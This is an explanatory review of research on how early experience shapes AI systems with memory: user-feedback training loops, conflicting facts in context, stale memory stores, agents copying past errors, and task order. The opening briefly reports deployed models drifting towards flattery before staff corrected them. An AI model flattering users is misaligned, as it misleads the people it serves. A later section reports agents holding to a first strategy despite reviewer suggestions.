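Cursor, OpenAI and Meta all report that their models quickly changed in an unwanted direction and that staff corrected them, within days at OpenAI and over the following versions at Meta. That is encouraging, but companies can only report the failures they notice. Comparing a model with its previous version would reveal a sudden rise in flattery or fall in editing, but not a preference that the first users introduced and every later version shares.

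Many more such loops may soon exist. In November 2026 Microsoft announced tools for them in Foundry, its platform for AI applications. According to Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, customers can use their own data to train supported models with reinforcement learning, and their experts can rate records of an agent's work. Each improvement becomes the baseline for the next. Many companies could then start with the same model and end up with different ones. But their work and preferences would also differ, so the differences between their models alone would not show that the order of their experience mattered.

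No one appears to have published a comparison of two live training loops that began with different early users. A company could run one by retraining two copies of a model on different groups of users for a month and then swapping the groups. It could also keep the original model in use as a control, as *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) did. That original model scored 44.8 in the first of 14 rounds and 45.1 in the last, which helped to rule out changes in the users as the cause of the trained model's gains. After the swap, both copies would have served the same two groups in opposite orders. If they differed more than two copies that served the groups in the same order, the order would have had an effect. The direction of the difference would show whether the first group (primacy) or the second (recency) had more influence.

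## Conflicting facts in a model's context: the first value against the latest

A note in a memory bank has no effect until the software loads it into the model's context. The context can then contain both old and new versions of the same fact. If a user said in March that they lived in Leeds and in June that they were moving to York, both notes may be in the context when the model answers a question about local buses.

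Psychologists call it proactive interference when old material makes new material harder to recall, and retroactive interference when new material makes old material harder to recall. An assistant usually needs the current fact, so proactive interference is the bigger risk.

### Thirty-nine models and two questions

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference in 39 language models. Each model read a long sequence that gave a value to each of 46 categories and then kept replacing those values. A very short sequence of this kind might run:

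fruit: apple; tool: saw; fruit: plum; tool: drill; fruit: pear; tool: hammer

Suppose the context gives the fruit as apple, then plum, then pear. A model shows retroactive interference if it answers "plum" or "pear" when asked for the first fruit. It shows proactive interference if it answers "apple" or "plum" when asked for the latest, but only "apple" would suggest that the first value has a special influence.

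In the experiment, each category had between 3 and 300 values, and the questions about the first and latest values used the same sequences. With three values, average accuracy was about 94% on either question. Accuracy on the first value was 96% with 50 values, then fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell to 3% with 300. People tested on similar tasks usually show the opposite pattern, in which new material interferes more with memory of old material than the old does with the new.

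Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model a score for each question, based on the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, but the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 and 22.

The o1 score of 22.0 looks odd. A model would get this score if it answered perfectly when given three values and got everything wrong when given ten or more, and o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, has the same score. Such a sudden collapse could come from missing answers, since 42.5% of all latest-value errors in the study contained no value. Five models from three companies also share a first-value score of 162.5. The general pattern is probably sound, but the scores of individual models need some caution.

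### Is this a primacy bias?

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that these models have a systematic primacy bias, and their curves show that models find the first value more easily than the latest one. The order of the sequence could explain part of this gap. The sequence starts with one value for each of the 46 categories, and the updates then arrive in shuffled order. A model can answer every first-value question from one block at the start, but the latest values are scattered.

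Wrong answers are a better test of whether early values have more influence. In 56% of errors on the latest value, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. With three values per category, these came on average from near the start of the sequence, at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Chattaraj and Raj report that only 14% were the first value. As updates accumulated, the average position moved towards the middle, where it would be if models picked an old value at random.

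In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias. They repeatedly reassigned one variable among unrelated lines and asked for its current value. Of the 333 errors made by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were old values of that variable. The table shows how often such errors were the most recent old value.

| Model | Old values in the context | Most recent old value | Expected from a random choice |
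|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54 of 54 errors | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 92 of 113 (81%) | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 72 of 164 (44%) | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1.6% |

None of these errors returned the first value. The models used outdated values but favoured the most recent of them, which is a recency effect.

The earlier *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which introduced the latest-value test that Chattaraj and Raj extended, suggests that the amount of interference matters. Errors clustered just before the correct value when there were few updates, and spread to much earlier values as updates increased. Under the heaviest load, models often invented values, but a substantial share of errors came from the first few values in the sequence. Overloaded models may therefore show real primacy, although this doesn't explain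 why Chattaraj and Raj found early errors in their shortest sequences.

The load also depends on how many facts the model must report at once. In a context of fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when Wang and Sun asked for the current values of two categories, but it was right less than 5% of the time when they asked for 46. An assistant that needs one user's address is much closer to the two-category case.

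### Why old values win

Two features of language models could favour early text. Most models use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens can influence everything that follows. Many also develop attention sinks, where the first few tokens receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning.

Training also contributes to these position effects. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. When asked to recall the whole list in any order, GPT-2 and Llama models tended to start from the beginning, as did a recurrent network, an older design that reads a list one item at a time. T5, which reads the list in both directions before answering, was equally likely to start anywhere. Training models to recall only the last few items produced a recency effect instead,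 and GPT-2 trained on both tasks was worst at recalling the middle. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the primacy effect without harming recall of the latest items.

These lists contained no updates, so the experiment helps explain why early items are easy to recall but not why an outdated value beats its replacement. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation of that which doesn't require primacy. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention:

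chance of the current value = a_current / (a_current + sum of a_old over all old values)

Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old value. With two old values, the chance of a correct answer is 3/5, or 60%. With eight it is 3/11, or 27%, and with 64 it is about 4%. When there are many old values, together they get more attention than the current one, even though each gets less. If the old values all get equal attention, the average position of the errors will also be near the middle of the sequence, as it was in Chattaraj and Raj's longer tests.

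When a model wrongly returns an old value, it still encodes the current one but fails to select it. A linear probe of Qwen2.5-7B's activations gave the current value an average probability of 85% on errors where the model returned an old value. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively suppressing outdated entries.

Wang and Sun told models partway through a sequence to forget all previous updates to a category. This improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange, in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant replies before more updates arrive, worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

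Labelling a particular value as outdated can also help. In 600 dialogues, Guo and colleagues repeated an old preference shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value 85% of the time and GPT-4o 19%. When they described the repeated preference as an earlier choice that was no longer current, the rates fell to 26% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0% for GPT-4o.

### Newer models and longer histories

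Recent reasoning models handle simple replacement of one value by another well. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave the current value in only 4 of 36 cases after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36. This weakens Chattaraj and Raj's suggestion that reasoning models may be poorly suited to tracking changing information.

Models still struggle to work out the current state from a long history. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files between 16 slots, then asked what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its failures happened because it ran out of space to reason. Both models got all 40 right when given a list of the current contents. The logs test calculation as well as memory, but the results are still a good reason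 for developers to store the current state alongside the history.

### Dates and overwriting

A memory system can deal with old versions of a fact before the model sees them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Most memory systems search for notes that resemble the question, which does little to separate the current note from an outdated one because both name the same cyclist. An ordinary search ranked an outdated note first for 53% of questions.

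Murshed then gave the top five notes to two language models and measured how often they gave the current answer.

| Treatment of old versions | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, rank by similarity | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Keep all, put the newer of the top two first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
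| Overwrite notes that look similar | 87.4% | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Overwrite with perfect matching | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

Showing the dates or overwriting the old version nearly solves the problem in this test. Ranking newer notes first without showing their dates lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 22.9 points. When Murshed reversed the order of the notes, this loss became a gain of 13.9 points, so this model, at least, again seems to favour whichever version it reads last.

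Dates help only if they are right, and overwriting works only if the system recognises that two notes concern the same fact. This is harder when a later note uses "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". When all later notes used short forms like this, the method that overwrites similar notes ranked the current value first for 51% of questions, down from 86%.

Overwriting can also destroy good information. *MoM* (2026) notes that a system can't recover from a wrong overwrite using its memory alone. Murshed found an example in ERASE, a method in which a language model edits related notes whenever a new one arrives. When GLM-4.6 made the edits, 98% of the final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-14B deleted some unrelated facts, and searches returned no version of 13% of the facts.

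Memory products don't always use the safeguards they have. In a smaller test on 150 facts, Graphiti, the software behind the memory service Zep, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid. But its default search didn't use the marks, and only 59% of final answers were correct. Putting valid facts first raised this to 89%. Another product, Mem0 2.0.11, no longer checked whether a new memory should replace an old one, and it returned no validity dates to help the model choose. LangMem updated its notes, but when GLM-4.6 managed them, it combined old and new values into histories, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 83% with Qwen2.5-14B.

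### Changes that nobody states

People often reveal a change without saying that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The system could not tell from the notes' dates that the injury rules out cycling, and it has no second note about commuting to overwrite the first.

Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right. It did well when asked directly whether a fact still held, with 92% correct in the simpler cases, but got only 30% right when the question assumed that the old fact was still true. The memory products Mem0 and Zep scored far lower, at 8.3% and 6.0%, but they used the older GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without them.

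LightMem, which scored highest of the existing memory systems at 17.8%, often found the new information but didn't use it. For direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time. When the question mentioned neither, the old evidence came first only 25.5% of the time. This suggests that the old note ranked highly because it resembled the question, and its age may not have mattered.

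When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' prototype immediately determines which old notes are still valid. It scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini. It improved greatly on direct questions and on questions that assumed the old fact was still true, but it applied the new information unprompted in fewer than half of cases.

### Keeping to the first plan

An early choice can also outlast contrary evidence within a single task. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "strategy lock-in" in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They analysed 1,338 runs in which coding agents had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it. The agents changed strategy between one training experiment and the next in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%), even when results were poor. The first strategy usually reflected the agent's own default. Claude Code, for example, mostly retrained all the model's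 weights, while Codex CLI mostly trained a small number of them. Early experience therefore didn't create the preference, but the first choice still shaped the rest of the run. When a human reviewer changed the plan before training began, the agent kept to the new plan just as firmly. In further runs, a second agent reviewed the results and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions that adjusted its current strategy and none of the 21 that would have switched it to another. Lim and colleagues also restarted three runs from a midpoint and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. All three scored higher than the originals, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its original strategy every time.

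## Agents that copy their own past answers

An agent that retrieves its own finished tasks uses them as worked examples. If it imitates an early wrong answer, its memory fills with records that support the mistake. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this cycle in agents whose weights never change.

### One mistake and three later tasks

When a task arrives, the software searches the store for records with similar inputs and puts them in the model's context as examples. The model answers, and if a judge accepts the answer, the software saves it with the task as a new record.

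When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's answer tends to resemble the retrieved answer too. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. For an agent that answers questions by writing code, they measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarised code. Experience following makes stored records useful, since a good record saves the agent from working out the method again, but agents also follow bad records.

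Suppose someone asks a hospital's agent how many patients received aspirin. The agent writes code that counts prescriptions, so a patient with three prescriptions counts three times, and the software stores the code with the answer. When someone asks about warfarin, the agent retrieves the aspirin record and reuses its code with a different drug name. A question about insulin then brings up both faulty records, which seem to confirm each other, and the agent repeats the error. When someone asks how many patients had a chest X-ray, the closest records are the three faulty ones, so the agent counts scans instead of patients. The store now holds four faulty records, and deleting the first would leave three that repeat its error.

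### What the agent keeps

Xiong and colleagues tested three realistic agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, using four past cases as examples. Another plans a car's route over the next few seconds, using one past case. The third uses three past cases to identify which of 34 types of attack is present in network traffic. They also built a synthetic task in which the model predicts the output of a hidden linear formula from six past cases.

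The health-records agent started with 100 correct records, and the driving agent worked through 2,000 tasks. Agents with fixed memory kept only their initial records. The others added either all their own answers or only those that a judge accepted. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini itself, and the better one was GPT-4.1-mini trained on 300 labelled answers. Strict selection compared each answer with the correct one, to imitate a careful human reviewer. In the synthetic task, the three judges were error limits of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0.

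Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese study group, gives the success rates from the published version:

| Task | Fixed memory | Store everything | Weak judge | Better judge | Strict selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 16.8% | 13.1% | 26.2% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| Driving | 40.1% | 32.3% | 36.9% | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| Network intrusion | 71.5% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
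| Synthetic | 67.5% | 55.5% | 63.2% | 67.4% | 71.0% |

On all four tasks, storing everything did worse than keeping the memory fixed. The weak judge also did worse than fixed memory on driving and the synthetic task. Fixed memory, storing everything and strict selection ranked in the same order in the study's first version, from 2025, but their intrusion results were much closer together, at 60.3%, 60.0% and 63.3% respectively. The size of the effect on that task therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

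Strict selection uses the correct answers, an advantage few deployed systems could match. It keeps mistakes out and gives the agent hundreds of new correct examples. In the first version, the health-records store grew from 100 records to 1,012.

### How errors build up

To measure the harm from copied errors, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a variant that retrieved the same past situations but saw each one's reference route instead of the agent's own plan. The variant did better from the start, and its lead kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on a weak judge. Under strict selection the lead shrank, and by about the 2,000th task the agent had overtaken the variant. Ida suggests that the reference routes, which came from human drivers, were not always the best possible, so some of the agent's own plans may have been better examples. In the synthetic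 task, where the correct answer is exact, the agent did not overtake the variant.

A simple model shows why the lead can keep growing even if the agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose the store starts with 100 correct records, and the agent answers each task by copying one record at random. A copy of a wrong record is always wrong, and a copy of a correct one goes wrong 5% of the time. If the software stores every answer, the share of correct records is roughly

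share correct = (100 / number of records)^0.05

After 2,000 tasks, about 14% of the records are wrong and the agent fails about 18% of new tasks. With error-free records, it would still fail only 5%.

### Deleting bad records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for removing records. The first deletes records that the agent rarely uses, which in the health-records store meant those that no search had returned in the last 200 tasks. The second deletes a record if it has served as an example at least five times and the average score on those later tasks is too low. The second rule takes little extra work, because a system that judges each new answer already has the scores.

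With strict selection, judging records by later results raised accuracy from 38.7% to 42.1% on health records and from 85.4% to 89.6% on network intrusion. It made little difference on the driving task and slightly lowered the score on the synthetic task. When Xiong and colleagues applied both rules in the first version, the health-records store ended with 248 records instead of 1,012, and accuracy was 42.9% instead of 38.9%.

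A correct answer can still be a poor example. Some of the deleted records had passed the strict check when they entered the store. They looked as relevant to later tasks as the records that stayed, but the agent's answers resembled them much less. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay.

Deleting an agent's past records can hurt its performance if the judge is weak. In the first version, with a language model as judge, deleting records based on their later results lowered driving success from 37.0% to 34.0% and intrusion accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same judge decided which records to add and which to delete, so it could keep bad records and delete good ones.

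When an early mistake leaves a wrong record that the agent keeps using, the rule against unused records doesn't remove it, but the record soon gathers enough bad results for the other rule to do so. However, each copy of the mistake has to gather its own bad results. In the hospital example, the aspirin record might be gone before the X-ray record has been used a fifth time.

### Is this lock-in?

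These experiments show that agents copy their past errors. But the experiments vary only which answers the software stores, not when errors occur, so the growing harm from storing every answer could come from early errors that multiply, from new errors that keep occurring, or from both.

In the copying model, earlier mistakes lead to more wrong records. A wrong answer to the first task leads on average to about 21 wrong records by the end of 2,000 tasks, including the original, while a wrong answer to the thousandth leads to about two. This primacy effect arises in the same way as in the Pólya urn. Real agents will differ from the model because they search for similar tasks and don't copy perfectly. For example, an early mistake about aspirin might spoil the answers to most later questions about drugs but have no effect on those about appointments.

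In one test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's initial memory, and performance fell quickly within 500 tasks even when the memory was fixed. Bad early records can therefore do harm, but the test can't show how long the harm would last, because an agent with fixed memory never receives better records.

Another test gives some evidence against lock-in. Xiong and colleagues imitated changing demand by sorting the health-records and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presenting the groups one after another. Under strict selection, results were close to those without sorting, and sometimes better in driving. Records from the first group evidently didn't stop the agents from handling the later groups. But strict selection had kept most errors out of the stored records, and the later groups brought different tasks rather than evidence against the earlier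 answers.

A direct test would plant the same twenty wrong records at different times. Some runs would receive them before the first task, others after the thousandth, and a third set not at all. All the runs would face the same tasks and later receive the same correct records about the same kinds of question. At intervals, the experimenter would switch off storage and measure accuracy on a separate, fixed set of tasks. Primacy would mean that the early errors had reduced final accuracy more than the late ones. The number of correct records needed to restore accuracy would measure lock-in. Deleting the twenty originals in some runs would show whether their copies are enough to sustain the mistake. Shuffling the tasks alone could reveal an order effect, but not whether early errors had caused it.

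### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Many agents use a language model to condense past answers into general lessons and revise those lessons as new tasks come in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that revision often spoils good lessons, although one might expect it to correct early mistakes.

Their clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without notes. It then wrote notes about the same puzzles, with the correct solutions available. When it processed all 19 together, it still solved every puzzle after 10 rounds and after 50. When it revised the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

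Zhang and colleagues had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, so part of a decline might occur because the model had first solved some of them by luck. A larger experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten rounds.

They then changed what the model could do when it updated its notes:

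| How the model handled new experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

A model that could only add new notes was 20 points more accurate when it couldn't see the earlier ones, so the earlier notes must have been distorting the later ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early lessons can anchor later revisions, which would be a form of primacy. But the experiment hid all the earlier notes at once, so it can't show whether the first notes had more influence than the most recent.

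Good early notes weren't locked in. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write notes on ALFWorld's household tasks, then let the weaker GPT-5 nano keep revising them using the same pool of experience. The notes became less useful to all three models that tried them. In another experiment, a single switch to a new type of puzzle was enough to overwrite some of the notes about the old type.

Stronger models had the same problem, even when a coding agent had full control over its own notes. GPT-5.5's accuracy peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400, below its 78% without notes. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without notes.

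Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and condensing them only selectively. This avoids damage from rewriting, but the agent can still copy errors from its records, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, unless something checks them first.

### Notes that agents ignore

A bad early note can do little harm if the agent doesn't use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use their memories by altering those memories and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed. They covered four memory systems and nine sets of tasks, and distinguished raw experience (step-by-step records of past tasks) from condensed experience (short lessons drawn from them). They shuffled the steps in the raw records or replaced the records with irrelevant ones. They also corrupted the lessons or replaced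 them with irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols.

Agents depended heavily on the raw records. In ALFWorld, a large Qwen3 model succeeded 78.4% of the time with its memory intact, 47.8% when irrelevant examples replaced its reference records, and 77.6% when meaningless symbols replaced its lessons. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the steps of the records it had collected while working. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its lessons intact and between 47% and 56% when they were tampered with. With only 100 questions, differences that small could be due to chance.

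The content of the lessons had little effect even in ReasoningBank, a system that stores nothing else. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols usually made little difference. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contains.

An early mistake is therefore more dangerous in a store of complete past answers, which agents do follow, than in a list of general lessons. The danger also depends on the type of task. On two other sets of fact-based questions, tampering with either kind of memory changed scores by only a few points, probably because the model could answer without help.

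However, these tests probably underestimate the harm of a bad lesson. Strings of symbols and remarks about art are easy to ignore, while a real early mistake would look like sensible advice. In one of Zhao and colleagues' failure cases, an agent had to find the refund due on a cancelled order. It followed a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and gave a wrong figure of $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the order and correctly reported $365.42. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated online shop, where one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

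## The same tasks in a different order: two tests of agents with memory

If an agent's early mistakes can multiply in its memory, the order of its tasks may affect how well it does them. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, by Qinyuan Ye and colleagues at Salesforce, tested this by giving agents the same web tasks in different orders. *PATH-Bench*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gave agents mostly helpful or mostly harmful experience and repeatedly retested them on one task to see what had changed.

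### Workflows and lessons

Ye and colleagues tested two ways of keeping notes. The first comes from *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), or AWM. When the agent finishes a task and a judge accepts the result, a language model rewrites the steps as a workflow, a short routine without the details specific to that task. For example, the steps for buying dry cat food might become a routine for finding any product.

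Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first saved a workflow for finding a place by name, then used it as the opening of a workflow for finding a place's zip code. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect. The agent improved fastest over roughly the first 40 map tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, AWM succeeded on 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows.

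*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from failures. Each of its notes has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. AWM, as Ye and colleagues ran it, puts every workflow into the agent's context, but ReasoningBank searches for the notes most relevant to the current task. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%.

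### How much identical runs differ

Most earlier studies of such agents ran them once, in one fixed order. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). They gave the note-writing model the true outcome of each task, whereas the original methods relied on a language model's judgement of whether the task had succeeded.

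Notes helped little even in the usual order. ReasoningBank scored 56.3% on WebArena, 1.5 points above the same agent without memory. That gain could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). GPT-5-mini without notes was slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had been with them, so there may have been less room for notes to help.

Memory also seemed to make results less repeatable. In 24 comparisons, covering two methods on 12 groups of tasks from the three benchmarks, the standard deviation across runs rose in 17, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues attribute this to early randomness compounding, because a chance success or failure changes the notes, which then change later results.

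The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread and both methods are compared with the same baseline runs. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, the standard deviation was 0.3 points without memory and 2.1 with AWM. But for a quarter of those tasks, the agent without memory passed in some runs and failed in others. If its results on different tasks are independent, that much inconsistency would typically give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which suggests the baseline runs agreed so closely by chance.

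Across all 12 groups, the same calculation gives a variance of about half what chance predicts for the baseline, 1.2 times for AWM and 1.5 times for ReasoningBank. Only the ReasoningBank result is much evidence that early chance compounds, and it is borderline. On WebArena in two task orders, ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven of 12 comparisons using the open model GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

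The noise is large enough to make a single run unreliable, whether or not memory adds to it. A pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, so cost is a weak excuse for stopping at one.

### An easy start

Task order had a clearer effect. Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks in two ways and ran each order three times. The table shows average success rates.

| Agent | WebArena, usual order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | VisualWebArena, usual order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
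|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Without memory, the agent scored 54.8% on WebArena and 54.9% on VisualWebArena. ReasoningBank therefore did about 4.5 points worse on shuffled WebArena tasks than the memory-free agent. Chance alone would move the memory-free agent's three-run average by only about half a point. Shuffling did more than slow learning, because an agent that learned nothing useful and ignored its notes would have matched the memory-free agent.

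The effect of task order varied. On GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank fell from 59.3% to about 46%, but on Reddit tasks its results were similar in all three orders. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled. In the household tasks of *Speculate with Memory*, shuffling also gave better results than grouping similar tasks together.

The usual order follows the tasks' identification numbers, which puts many easy tasks first. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed around 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of those numbered above 150. They suggest that the benchmarks' builders wrote simple tasks first. An agent that starts with easy tasks can collect sound notes before it needs them, while one that starts with hard tasks fills its memory with the results of failed attempts.

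This explanation is plausible but untested, because a shuffle changes much more than the difficulty of the first tasks. A better test would sort the tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy, as *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) did. Its agent ReMem, which can prune and reorganise its notes while it works, did well in both orders and best when the hard tasks came first. Agents therefore don't always need an easy start to learn from notes.

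A success rate averaged over the whole run also can't show which order left the agent with the better memory, because the same notes raise the average more if the agent has them before the hard tasks than after. Comparing the memories themselves requires a separate set of tasks at the end.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did use such a set in *Is One Score Enough?*, though with only one task order. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, tests the memory on unseen tasks and retests the agent on old ones. On a benchmark of programming interfaces, AWM raised the success rate of a small Qwen3 model from 64.5% to 73.9% during the run. On unseen tasks of the same kind, the model scored 65.0% with AWM and 67.8% without memory. Agents retested on a task immediately after updating their notes on it often gained less than five points. Forgetting generally increased with further updates.

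A fixed order makes some of these results hard to interpret. On ALFWorld's household tasks, AWM's running success rate fell from a peak of 100% to 51.4%. The agent without memory finished at 52.9%, so the drop may only mean that the easier tasks came first there too.

### Lessons that did not fit

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's notes to find out what had gone wrong. Many notes contained sensible advice that the agent couldn't follow. The model that wrote them lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, so it recommended programming interfaces. Agents retrieved such notes more and more often as the runs went on. Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

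Some notes came from failures that the agent misunderstood. In one task, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that might help. The agent should have found a mouth guard on the shopping site, but it gave general medical advice and failed. It then saved a note about collecting a patient's details before recommending treatment. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 one day, but a faulty checker expected "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then saved a note to look for purchases made through other accounts.

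In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) found similar trouble with failure scores. Hu studied agents that meet each task only once, as they might where actions have lasting consequences. On Toolathlon, a varied set of tool-use tasks, agents that built up a playbook of advice did not consistently beat agents that didn't. Hu then examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had some problem with the benchmark itself, and in 35 the agent also made a mistake. Because Hu selected tasks that agents failed, these figures don't apply to the whole benchmark, but they show how easily an agent could learn the wrong lesson from a low score. In a separate experiment, giving the system that edits the playbook its own memory brought no reliable gain.

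An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a success. One WebArena task asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site didn't show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page address and used the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. It multiplied the result by about 1.3 to allow for bends in the road and correctly answered yes. It then saved this method as a reliable fallback, and later agents in the same run used it to estimate travel times instead of using the site's route finder.

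Chance determined whether this note appeared at all, and the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it. This is the study's best example of an early accident that spreads. It is weaker evidence of primacy, because a note written early can be retrieved in more tasks, even if it has no more influence on each one. Ye and colleagues also didn't measure how much the note reduced accuracy.

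Ye and colleagues then tried three improvements to the note-writing step. They gave the model the detailed scoring rules after each task, told it which clicks and entries had failed, and instructed it to avoid programming interfaces and requests for confirmation. Each change helped a little. Combined, the changes raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffle and by 1.1 points on the second, without lowering its score in the usual order. They calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. Both results remained below the 54.8% of the agent without memory, so bad specifications explain only part of the problem.

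### One test task and many histories

Yang and colleagues wanted to control what an agent had experienced before a test, which shuffling doesn't do. They write the agent's expected performance as

P_q(H) = expected score on task q after working through history H

Here q is a fixed probe task and H is an ordered list of earlier tasks. Performance is path-dependent if P_q(H) changes with the content and order of H. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that does better after relevant practice than after irrelevant practice, even if the order makes no difference.

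Only their pilot study kept the tasks the same and changed the order. Four agents worked through 50 tasks in two orders, three times each. One agent, Clin, had the best average score in the first order and the worst in the second. Small differences in scores can change the ranks, so this result shows that comparisons between agents are unstable, but not that order has a large effect.

For the main benchmark, Yang and colleagues chose 120 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 120 tool-use tasks from WildToolBench. They measured how much each task helps with each other task by using it as a worked example:

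gain from i to j = score on j after seeing i − score on j alone

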